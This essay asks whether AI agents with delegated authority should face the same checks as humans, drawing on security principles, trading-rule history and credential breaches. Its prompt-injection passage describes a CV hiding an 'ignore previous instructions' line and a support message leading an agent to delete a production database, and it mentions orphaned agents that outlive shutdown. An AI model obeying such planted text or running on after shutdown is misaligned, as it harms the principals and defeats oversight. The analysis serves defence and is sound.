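# Should AI agents with delegated authority face the same checks as humans?

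## Delegated authority and the checks at issue

Delegated authority is power to act that a person or organization, the principal, has given to another party. Companies have long delegated to employees, contractors and scheduled scripts. They now also delegate to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that choose and carry out actions through software tools with limited human supervision. An agent that pays invoices or repairs code needs credentials, and organizations often give it broad ones. They also often let it skip checks that an employee with the same powers would face, such as a second person's approval or a fresh login. The usual reason is that someone with authority already gave the agent its permissions. The dispute is over whether that grant justifies the exemption. Here, "inspection" means any check on an actor who already holds authority, whether a decision about a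 single action, another person's approval, monitoring or a log.

### One deletion, two routes

Suppose an administrator wants to delete a production database, the live copy that customers depend on, at a company that uses Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. If the company is careful, she does not have that power by default. In the terms of Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management service, she is "eligible" for a role that includes it and must activate the role first. She signs in with a password and a second factor, such as a code on her phone, chooses a duration up to a maximum set by the company, and types a reason. A designated approver receives an email and accepts or refuses. If the approver accepts, she can delete the database until the chosen period ends and the role lapses. Auditors can later download the history. Microsoft's *Using Azure AD Privileged Identity Management for elevated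 access* describes a similar routine for Microsoft's own staff, with a management review and sometimes compulsory training before anyone gets elevated rights.

Now suppose a cleanup program deletes the same database. It runs under an automated account (also called a service account or non-human identity), which only software uses. The account has a token, a digital credential that lets whoever presents it use a service within stated limits. The program sends the token with its request. The platform checks that the token is genuine and that the account's role permits deletion, then deletes the database. Nobody gives a reason for the deletion or approves it, and the role has no expiry date because the company assigned it permanently.

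The program did pass two checks, authentication and authorization. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and the program passed it with its token. Authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks, and the program passed because its role allowed the action. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for the particular request. Logging, which records who did what and when, is separate from both checks, since a system may log or fail to log any action, authorized or not.

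The administrator's extra steps do not reflect any extra power. Microsoft notes that a person with an eligible role gets the same access as a person with a permanent one, and that the only difference is that some people do not need it all the time. Her colleague's approval covered the role for a period, and within that period she could delete one database or ten. An agent on equal terms with her would therefore need a reason to hold the role today, somebody's agreement to that, an end time and a record, but not a human's consent for every action.

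The tools behind her route are called privileged-access management. *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector* (Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) lists their functions. It is a draft guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which stopped work on it in 2022. A credential vault stores powerful passwords and keys. One function on NIST's list is hiding those passwords even from the people who use them, so an administrator can work on a server without learning a secret that she could leak or reuse. Time-limited rights work as in the Azure example. Some products also filter individual commands, and NIST gives disk formatting as an example of a command that a company might want to block.

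Session recording also needs a broker that sits between the administrator and the machine she is working on. Open Security Architecture, a library of security patterns, recommends a design in which the broker logs keystrokes and keeps video for replay. The design includes an emergency "break-glass" route that bypasses the normal approval flow. Anyone who uses it needs authorization from two people, leaves a full audit trail and automatically loses the rights afterwards. Companies do exempt humans from ordinary checks, then, but this design requires a better record when they do. The technique isn't restricted to people, since the design also covers service accounts, which reach the control system through software calls where a person would file a request.

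### Complete mediation and least privilege

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* proposed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, and security engineers still judge such arrangements by them.

Saltzer and Schroeder state the principle of complete mediation in one sentence: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They advise scepticism about every proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. A long-lived token is much like a remembered result. Somebody decided, perhaps two years ago, that the cleanup program could delete databases, and the platform still acts on that decision.

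Saltzer and Schroeder recognized that checking again can also cause problems. If an owner revokes access to a file while someone is using it, letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting the user off may ruin the work. For AI agents that pass tasks to one another, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that a revocation in the middle of a long task must stop the agents, so a check at the start is not enough. The paper also describes "orphaned instances", which are agents that keep running after someone shuts down the supervising agent that launched them.

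Least privilege is the rule that "every program and every user" should have only the privileges the job requires. It limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. The cleanup program, for example, might be allowed to delete test databases and nothing else.

The colleague's approval is an application of a third principle on the list, separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the principle "where feasible", and they regarded none of their principles as absolute. They treated a violation as a symptom of potential trouble and called for a careful review to make sure that the designer had dealt with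 the trouble or that it did not matter. By that standard, software may be exempted from a check if someone can give the reason for the exemption.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Valid credentials are not enough by themselves to justify what software does. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy showed why with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

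Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also made the compiler record statistics on which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the compiler's own directory, SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a special permission, the "home files license", to write files in that directory. The directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler held the license for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

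No check failed, because the customer was entitled to run the compiler and the compiler was entitled to write in SYSX. But the compiler held authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and it had no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file. It was a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. The case also shows a gap in complete mediation as commonly applied. The operating system checked the request to open BILL, but it checked the compiler's authority when the customer's was the one that mattered. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) therefore calls for checking both an AI agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited through delegation at every action, as they stand at the time of the request.

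Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate reasons to send output there. Blocking only BILL would not protect the other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they included fourteen "ands" and "ors".

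Hardy's own solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as an unforgeable ticket. A capability both identifies a file and conveys the right to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for STAT, and the customer would give it a ticket for the debugging file. A customer with no ticket for BILL could not give the compiler one. In this design, Hardy wrote, "no authority checking mechanisms are executed", because possession of the ticket is itself proof of authority. Hardy thus anticipated both sides of the debate, since he showed how a properly authorized program can do harm and proposed to prevent that harm with less checking.

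Prompt injection is the modern form of his problem. An outsider plants text in material that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, a process that does not separate instructions from data.

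For this reason David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Hardy could remove the confusion by redesigning his compiler, but David C argues that it may never go away completely in a language model and that developers should plan for what remains. He mainly advises them to use ordinary software outside the model to limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces. He also recommends logging tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may give early warning.

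In the database example, an outsider might write a support message that leads the cleanup agent to delete the production copy. The agent's token would be genuine and its role would cover the deletion. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which an agent uses the human user's authority to follow untrusted content. An agent that lacks a permission can also get around authorization by asking an agent that has it, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

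### Zero trust

Corporate security has moved toward repeated checks for reasons that had little to do with AI. In older networks, a user who had logged in could reach a great deal, and so could an intruder who got inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) gives NIST's definition of the alternative. Zero trust assumes that an attacker may already be on the network, so systems grant a request no trust based on where it comes from or on an earlier login. The checks apply to applications and other non-human entities as well as people.

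The architecture separates deciding from enforcing. A policy engine decides whether to grant access, using the company's rules and facts such as the state of the device, the time of day and the requester's past behaviour, and logs the result. A policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection and issuing any credential for the session. An enforcement point in the path of the request lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues call the area beyond that point an "implicit trust zone", where everyone is trusted at least to the level that the last checkpoint established. Their example is an airport boarding area, where all the passengers have passed through security and are considered trusted. Zero trust tries to shrink this zone by moving the checkpoint as near as possible to what it protects.

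NIST's version is less strict than the name suggests. The definition refers to "per-request" decisions, but under the tenets a company grants access per session, and it may have done the evaluation behind that session "sometime recently". Permission for one resource does not carry over to another. During a session, the company's policy determines when to check again, such as when the user asks for a new resource or behaves oddly, and the policy is supposed to balance security against availability, usability and cost. A company can therefore follow the standard without making a fresh decision about every action. The document also warns that software agents may face weaker authentication requirements than people do.

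### Three questions and five arguments

Discussions of "checking" an agent usually conflate three choices that an organization can make separately: whether software should authorize each action, whether a human should approve it, and whether the system should log it. The break-glass route drops the usual approval but keeps the log. A company could also let an agent act without any human approval while an enforcement point tests every call it makes. The arguments for exemption differ depending on which check they address.

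The most natural argument for exempting an agent from checks is that its principal has already passed them, but this argument gets weaker as the agent chooses more of its own steps. The administrator proved who she was and obtained the rights, and the agent is only doing what she could have done by hand, so on this view checking the agent means inspecting one decision twice. Agency law also treats an agent's authorized act as the principal's own. The argument is nearly right for a fixed script, because whoever has reviewed the script has reviewed what it will do. With a more autonomous agent, according to Surapani and colleagues, the model's plan, the documents it retrieved, the output of other tools and details the model filled in all come between the request and the action. The principal approved the goal and may never have seen the rest. Even where the argument holds, it does not justify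 going without a log.

Checks also take time and money, and more of both as agents work faster. An agent that makes thousands of calls an hour cannot wait for a person to approve each one. Automatic checks require someone to write and maintain the policies, and the policy engine becomes a new point of failure. Rose and colleagues concede that if it becomes unreachable, an entire enterprise might stop functioning. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, would have systems refuse any action they cannot verify, even during an outage, so under their scheme an outage will sooner or later block legitimate actions. Still, the time and money that checks take are mainly an argument against human approval, since software can make authorization decisions about as fast as other software requests them. Speed is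 also a reason to have checks, because it leaves people less time to notice a mistake before the agent has repeated it.

Approvers also stop reading the requests. Someone who receives a hundred a day and finds nothing wrong with them learns to click yes, and from then on the approval adds delay but no judgement. This conflicts with another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, that a protection mechanism must be easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine. The problem is a strong objection to frequent human approval, but it doesn't apply to automatic authorization or logs.

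A good record might justify giving an agent some latitude, as it does with an employee. Zero trust allows for this, because past behaviour is one of the facts that the policy engine may use. If an agent has carried out ten thousand cleanups without an error, a company can reasonably require fewer approvals for the next one. But the company needs logs to establish that record. A record of ordinary cleanups is also weak evidence of how the agent will respond to a message written to mislead it. If the company has since put a newer model behind the same account, much of the record comes from a different system.

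The best of the arguments is that if an agent can reach only a disposable copy of the database, there is little for anyone to approve. Hardy's capabilities are the principled version of this. A program receives exactly the capabilities its task needs, which makes separate checks unnecessary. David C passes on a related rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's material it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more power than the stranger. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for lighter handling of permissions in low-risk settings, to reduce friction, and strict gating in high-stakes ones, because of the confused deputy problem.

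Even so, a tight environment mostly moves the check elsewhere. Someone has to decide what goes inside the boundary, and something has to enforce it every time the agent tries to cross. A tight environment also can't make the assigned task itself harmless, because an agent whose job is to delete production databases needs the power to delete them.

### Exemption by default

Each of these arguments supports lighter checks of some kind for some actions. None of the works named so far argues that an agent should be exempt from all inspection because its principal holds the authority, though someone may have made that case elsewhere. Bucci and Lu argue the opposite, that the conditions on a delegation apply to software just as they would to a human delegate in an equivalent role, and that only the enforcement mechanism changes. If anything, they see a reason to be stricter with software, because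 a human delegate who is unsure of the limits can ask or decline to act.

The exemption seems to come mostly from the way products work. According to Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* (role-based access control), a company can make users eligible for a role but cannot do the same for applications and other automated accounts, "because they can't perform the activation steps". Microsoft designed those steps for a person who has a phone and can give a reason. A company that wants a program to have the role must therefore assign it as active from the outset, and can do so without concluding that the program deserves more trust than the administrator. The company can set an end date or make the assignment permanent.

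Vocabulary has a similar effect. *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1*, an April 2025 press release on Business Wire, reports a survey by the security vendor CyberArk in which 88% of respondents said that their organization applied the term "privileged user" only to humans. According to the release, 42% of machine identities have privileged or sensitive access. CyberArk sells products for this problem and has an interest in alarming numbers, but the 88% figure describes how organizations define a term. A company that defines its privileged users as people will tend to buy, configure and audit its privileged-access tools for people.

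## The US market access rule and the Knight Capital losses

The US stock market is a hard test of the argument that software works too fast for checks, because trading programs there send orders in thousandths or even millionths of a second. Before 2011, a large share of those orders reached the exchanges without any check by the brokers under whose authority they were sent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, then required automatic checks before orders go out. In 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its own order router lacked adequate checks.

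### Naked access

Only broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, can be members of a US stock exchange. An investment fund that is not a member has to trade through a firm that is. Funds used to send their orders to a broker, which passed them on under its own market participant identifier. During the 2000s, brokers increasingly let customers use this identifier, so the customers' computers sent orders under the broker's name. The SEC's 2010 rule proposal, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, pointed out that the broker remained legally responsible for all of this trading.

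With "direct market access", a customer's orders passed through the broker's systems before reaching the exchange, whereas with "sponsored access" they went straight to the exchange. Some brokers that sponsored customers applied no controls before the trade, which traders called "naked" or "unfiltered" access. Such a broker might not know what a customer was doing under the broker's identifier and had no way to stop it. Some brokers relied on the customer's assurance that it had suitable controls.

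The shorter route saved time, which matters when a strategy depends on reaching a price before competitors do. It also helped funds keep their methods confidential, lowered their commissions and exchange fees, and brought business to brokers and exchanges. By the time the SEC acted, naked access accounted for an estimated 38 percent of daily US share trading, according to *A Return to Modesty* (2010), the law firm WilmerHale's analysis of the final rule.

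The SEC's proposal describes several accidents that better controls might have prevented or limited. In September 2009 Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits. The exchange had sent Southwest alerts during the day, but the trading continued until the close. In 2005 a trader at the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen but instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen. A program that compared the order with the market price would have blocked this human error.

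Algorithms could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. The SEC also calculated that if one malfunctioned and kept sending orders at that rate, averaging 300 shares at $20 a share, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. In announcing it, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro compared naked access to giving your car keys to a friend who has no licence and letting him drive alone (SEC, 2010). Under the rule, she said, the broker would have to stay in the car and keep control of it.

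In zero trust terms, the rule puts an enforcement point between the trader and the exchange. Software must test each order before it leaves and reject it if it fails. The broker sets a credit limit for each customer in advance, and a capital limit for its own trading, and the software rejects any order that would take the total over the limit. The software must also check for mistakes, such as a price far from the market's, an unusual size or a duplicate order. WilmerHale gives the example of a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. Finally, the software must enforce market regulations, for instance by rejecting an order in a stock that the customer is not allowed to trade.

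The SEC expected brokers to set each customer's limit based on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to document the decision. An order counts towards the limit once the broker sends it, even if it has not been filled. The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report of each trade immediately, but they may take longer to check for fraud or manipulation.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive" control of these checks, so it can no longer rely on a customer's assurance. It may buy the software from an outside company if that company is independent of the customer and only the broker can decide to change the settings. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

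The rule does not distinguish between people and programs. It covers brokers' own orders, orders they handle for customers in the traditional way, and orders from a sponsored customer's algorithm, because the SEC saw the same risks in all of them. It does not require a human to approve each order.

### Exceptions and the cost of delay

The SEC received 47 comment letters and adopted the rule largely as proposed, with a few concessions that WilmerHale describes. One applies to routing brokers, which an exchange may use to send an order elsewhere when it cannot match a better price displayed there. The SEC decided that these brokers did not need to repeat most of the checks, because the order had just passed the first broker's.

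The SEC accepted that a routing broker need not repeat checks someone else has already done, but only within narrow limits. The broker must still block erroneous and duplicate orders, so that its handling does not add risk. It also loses the exception if its routing is more complex and involves new decisions. An AI agent constantly makes new decisions, so by the SEC's reasoning it would not qualify.

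The SEC also let a broker hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker-dealer and knows more about whoever is ultimately trading. The two firms must sign a contract dividing the work, but the first broker remains responsible for the result and cannot hand over the financial limits. In guidance from April 2014, summarized in JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff said that the customer must not be trading for its own account. A broker may also use a risk model to count only part of the value of orders that may never find a buyer or seller, as long as it monitors the model's accuracy.

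These concessions did not remove the delay for most orders. *Market Access Rule Debated* (Flanagan, 2011) reported an objection from Adam Afshar, the head of a robotic trading firm built around AI, in November 2011, as the credit and capital limits were about to take effect. He argued that the rule could create a two-tier market in which brokers traded faster than their customers.

Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues studied the effects of the limits in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (2021). The checks slowed orders and forced some strategies that depended on speed out of the market, but trading also became cheaper. This happened because the checks protected firms that continuously post prices at which they will buy or sell. When news arrives, a very fast trader can take an outdated price before the firm changes it, and the firm charges everyone a little more to cover such losses.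 Once the checks had slowed the fastest traders, these firms could update their prices in time. They lost less, and competition made them pass the whole saving on to the people who traded with them.

Part of that result is specific to trading, where firms race each other and slowing one helps another. Nobody gains when a coding agent waits for a check. The result does show that a market where most orders take milliseconds can check those orders automatically and keep working, and even improve. Firms whose advantage was speed lost the most.

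### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. By August 2012, the rule had applied to it in full for eight months. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, traces the losses to a router named SMARS. The router split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other venues.

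Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part in a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, which was starting on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. The function relied on a counter to stop it once the child orders had filled the parent. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test Power Peg again. After that, if Power Peg was switched on, it would keep sending child orders even when the parent had been filled.

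In late July, a technician installing the new code missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the work.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending a group of employees emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees did not generally read them. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

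When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded them as complete, but that information never reached SMARS. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, covering over 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

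In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also still had Power Peg, so more customer orders began to trigger it.

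### The missing controls

SMARS had the authority to send every one of these orders. Knight's checks examined orders before they reached SMARS, when there were only 212 ordinary customer orders. The mistake arose later, inside SMARS, and Knight had no adequate check on what came out. The SEC's example of such a check is a control that compares the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it. One price limit did apply to child orders, but it did not cover orders that, like all 212 of these, arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

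Knight's financial limits had no effect on the router either. Trades that the system could not match to a customer's order went into a holding account, the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit. At the average rate that morning, the unwanted positions would have passed that limit in about a second, but Knight had not connected it to any software that could stop orders.

Senior employees saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. They were using PMON, a monitoring tool that showed positions only after trades had taken place. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so users had to know them already. When volume was high, it lagged and gave inaccurate figures.

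PMON could not have stopped the trading even if it had been accurate, because it had no connection to order entry. It could only give staff information, and they then had to find the faulty system and shut it down. Doing so was slow because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources and Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a system from the market. The SEC said the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight's router was making nearly 1,500 trades a second, so each minute of delay added almost 90,000 more.

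Knight already used the kind of control that the router needed in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit. The router had no such control, and nothing in the SEC's order suggests that Knight left it out to save time. In its compliance reviews, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, another part of the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but did not look more broadly at how it prevented erroneous orders. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when a firm trusts its own software than of a firm deliberately trading safety for speed.

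The SEC censured Knight, imposed a $12 million penalty and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

### Keeping a running total

Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably not have stopped them. The SEC's imaginary faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, or $6,000. Suppose a firm limits single orders to $10,000 and total orders to $2 million. Every order would pass the first limit, but the 334th would bring the total to $2,004,000, so the firm should reject it, about a third of a second after the algorithm starts.

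A program that looks at each order separately has no reason to reject the 334th, which is identical to the first. It would accept all 120,000 orders in the SEC's two minutes, and their combined value would be 360 times the firm's limit. To enforce the limit, the program has to remember what it has already accepted. If *T* is the total so far and *v* is the value of the new order, it accepts the order only when

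*v* ≤ $10,000 and *T* + *v* ≤ $2,000,000,

and then replaces *T* with *T* + *v*.

Keeping *T* accurate is harder when several servers send orders at once. Suppose *T* is $1,992,000 and two servers each receive a $6,000 order at the same moment. If both read the total before either updates it, both accept, and the firm ends up at $2,004,000, over its $2 million limit. The firm could make the servers take turns, which would slow orders down, or it could give each server part of the limit. WilmerHale notes that the SEC accepts a similar solution, in which a broker sets a separate limit at each exchange and the limits add up to the customer's total. With eight servers, each would get $250,000, enough for 41 of these orders, and together they could not exceed $2 million even if they never communicated. But a busy server may use up its share while the others still have room.

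The firm also has to decide whether to limit the difference between its purchases and sales or their total. Knight's unwanted purchases exceeded its unwanted sales by about $350 million, but together they came to $6.65 billion. A limit on the difference would have missed most of the exposure.

AI agents raise the same problem of memory. Cloudflare's design for checking them uses state that accumulates over a task. Research on continuous authorization includes tests with a simulated trading agent.

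### Enforcement and changes since Knight

The settlement with Knight and a proceeding against Wedbush Securities were among the SEC's first enforcement actions under the rule, according to *Recent regulatory developments provide some clarifications regarding the market access rule*. Brokers still have trouble complying, according to the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Some firms set limits that are unreasonable for their business or leave certain types of order out of their price checks. Others raise a limit temporarily without making sure it goes back down. FINRA also criticizes firms for relying on separate controls without considering them together. A customer can then send an excessive number of messages through different connections without any one control detecting it.

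FINRA's report also describes a limited role for human approval. A "hard" block stops an order outright. With a "soft" block, an employee reviews the order and documents the reason for releasing it, and a supervisor separately reviews those reasons. People review only the flagged orders, so they can still use their judgement in a system too fast for them to approve every order.

In June 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing a rule that generally keeps trading venues from executing share orders at worse prices than those displayed elsewhere. The exception for routing brokers refers to that rule, so *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) would also remove the exception for shares and keep it for listed options. The SEC describes this change as a conforming amendment and does not argue that the exception was unsafe. Finance Magnates' *The SEC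 Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* reports that the comment period ended on 17 August and that the proposal set no date for a final vote.

### Actions that are harder to measure than orders

Rule 15c3-5 is workable partly because an order has only a few fields, such as the security, the quantity, the price and whether to buy or sell. A program can compare the order's price with the market's, calculate the order's value and add that value to a total. Some actions by AI agents can be checked in a similar way. A company can limit how much money an agent spends or how many records it deletes, both per action and in total.

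Much of an agent's other work has no such measure. Changing one line of a configuration file may do nothing or may expose every customer's data, and there is no market price to show that the change is abnormal. A running total of lines changed would reveal little about the danger. The company would need a check based on what the line does and what the agent's task was.

Even in trading, the required checks do not verify that the customer wanted the order. If an outsider used prompt injection to mislead a trading agent, the agent could buy the wrong shares all day without breaking a limit. The limit would still cap the loss.

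FINRA has not yet set out an equivalent of the market access rule for AI agents. Its 2026 report suggests that autonomous agents may need new kinds of oversight, including tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Those suggestions leave firms to decide which actions to stop, whereas Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to run specified checks on an order and reject it if it fails.

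## Attacks through trusted automated accounts

Companies often exempt software from further checks because they have already vetted it. Once an administrator has reviewed an application or an employee has agreed to install it, its credential is enough. But a thief can use that credential just as easily, because the service receiving the request checks only the credential. In three large breaches between 2023 and 2026, attackers used applications and tools that the victims had approved.

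### The "lower bar" for software

Rose and colleagues described this risk in 2020, in section 5.7 of NIST's document on zero trust. They were writing only about AI and other software agents that manage security on a company's network, sometimes in place of a human administrator. Such an agent interacts directly with the policy engine, so whoever controls the agent may be able to loosen the rules for everyone else.

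How these agents should authenticate was still "an open issue". Rose and colleagues warned that an agent might face a "lower bar for authentication" than a human doing the same work, and contrasted an API key with multifactor authentication. An API key is a secret string that, like a token, works for anyone who presents it. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, so a stolen password isn't enough.

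Rose and colleagues saw two ways to exploit the difference. An attacker who can interact with the agent might trick it into acting on the attacker's behalf, which makes the agent a confused deputy. An attacker who obtains the agent's credentials can impersonate it. They worried more that automated security software would mistake harmless actions for attacks, or attacks for normal activity.

They also acknowledged that zero trust offers only limited protection against a stolen credential. Someone who has a human resources employee's login and company laptop may still be able to open the employee database, because the account is allowed to. Zero trust should keep the intruder out of systems beyond the account's normal access, and a policy engine that considers past behaviour may detect unusual activity. Both protections are weaker when the account's normal access is very wide.

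### Login policies for people and for applications

Entra ID, the service that handles sign-ins for Azure and Microsoft 365, lets a company attach conditions to logins through a feature called Conditional Access. A typical policy requires a second factor from every user or blocks logins from certain countries. According to Microsoft's documentation, policies aimed at users do not block requests from service principals, which are the identities applications use in a company's Entra directory. A policy that requires a second factor from "all users" therefore does not apply to service principals.

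An application cannot supply a second factor or activate a role. Microsoft's documentation on application identities adds that they often have no formal lifecycle, so nobody removes them when the work ends, and that they must store their secrets somewhere. It concludes that they are at higher risk of compromise than user accounts. When Microsoft began requiring multifactor authentication for administering Azure in October 2024, it exempted application identities. It also advised customers who ran automated jobs under ordinary user accounts to move them to application identities.

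Microsoft sells a separate form of Conditional Access for applications. It can block an application that connects from outside an approved range of network addresses, or one that Microsoft's risk detection has flagged. But it covers only applications that a company has registered for use in its own directory. It doesn't cover other vendors' applications or "managed identities", whose credentials Azure manages.

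In November 2025, Microsoft previewed access policies in Entra for AI agents that have their own identities. A company can use them to block any agent it has not approved, or any that Microsoft rates as high-risk. Entra applies the policy when the agent requests a token. This makes the agent's treatment closer to that of an employee logging in, but Entra does not check each action the agent then takes. The service that accepts the token controls what the agent can do with it.

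### Microsoft's test application, 2023–24

Microsoft had trouble with its own application identities before it offered that protection. In January 2024, the company disclosed in *Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* that hackers had read the email of senior executives and of employees in its legal and cybersecurity teams. The US and British governments link the group, Midnight Blizzard, to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attack began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January.

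Six days after the disclosure, Microsoft explained how the hackers got in, in guidance for other companies' security teams. The hackers guessed the password of an account in an old test environment that lacked multifactor authentication on that account. From there they took over an old test application, which for some reason had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They then created new applications and used the test application to grant those applications a role in the company's mail system. The role allows an application to open every mailbox in an organization.

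An employee would have needed a second factor to sign in to her email, and she would have seen one mailbox. At a company that uses privileged-access management as Microsoft recommends, an administrator who wanted the wider role would have had to activate it and give a reason. The hackers' applications needed only their own credentials, and once they had the role, their permissions covered each request to open a mailbox.

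Software escaping a human check only partly explains the case, because the account with the guessed password was an ordinary login that should have had a second factor. Microsoft said its current policies would require one if a team set up the same environment today. The first mistake was exempting an account that seemed unimportant, and the test application's permissions made that mistake serious.

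Microsoft's investigators found the intrusion by using logs to review how programs had been using the mail system and comparing this with the group's known habits. The logs did not stop the hackers from reading the mail. In March 2024, Microsoft reported that the group was using secrets found in the stolen messages to try to gain further access, and had reached some source code and internal systems. The following month, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to look for exposed credentials in their correspondence with Microsoft and replace them.

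Microsoft promised to apply its current security standards to its older systems even where this disrupted existing business processes. It said that by September 2024 it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, the separate customer environments within its cloud. Most of this was routine cleanup, but it left fewer applications to check.

### The Drift tokens, 2025

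In the next case, the attackers did not need to break into most of their victims' systems. Businesses used Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the US company Salesloft, to talk to potential customers on their websites. Many connected it to Salesforce, the online service where they kept sales contacts and support requests. Once an administrator approved the connection, Drift received tokens under the OAuth standard that let it act in the business's Salesforce account without learning the password. Drift stored these tokens for all its customers.

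According to Salesloft, an investigation by the security firm Mandiant found that an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account, where it kept source code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Google's threat intelligence group reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers. Google said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected.

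The attackers could use the tokens to read whatever each customer had let Drift read. They searched the exported text for passwords and keys to other cloud services, which people often paste into support requests. Google later found that tokens for Drift's email connection had also given the attackers access to a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. It advised customers to treat every token Drift had held as compromised.

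Since 2022, Salesforce has required customers to use multifactor authentication for employees who log in through its normal interface, but not for connections between programs. An attacker with Drift's token therefore did not need the second factor that would have been required with an employee's stolen password.

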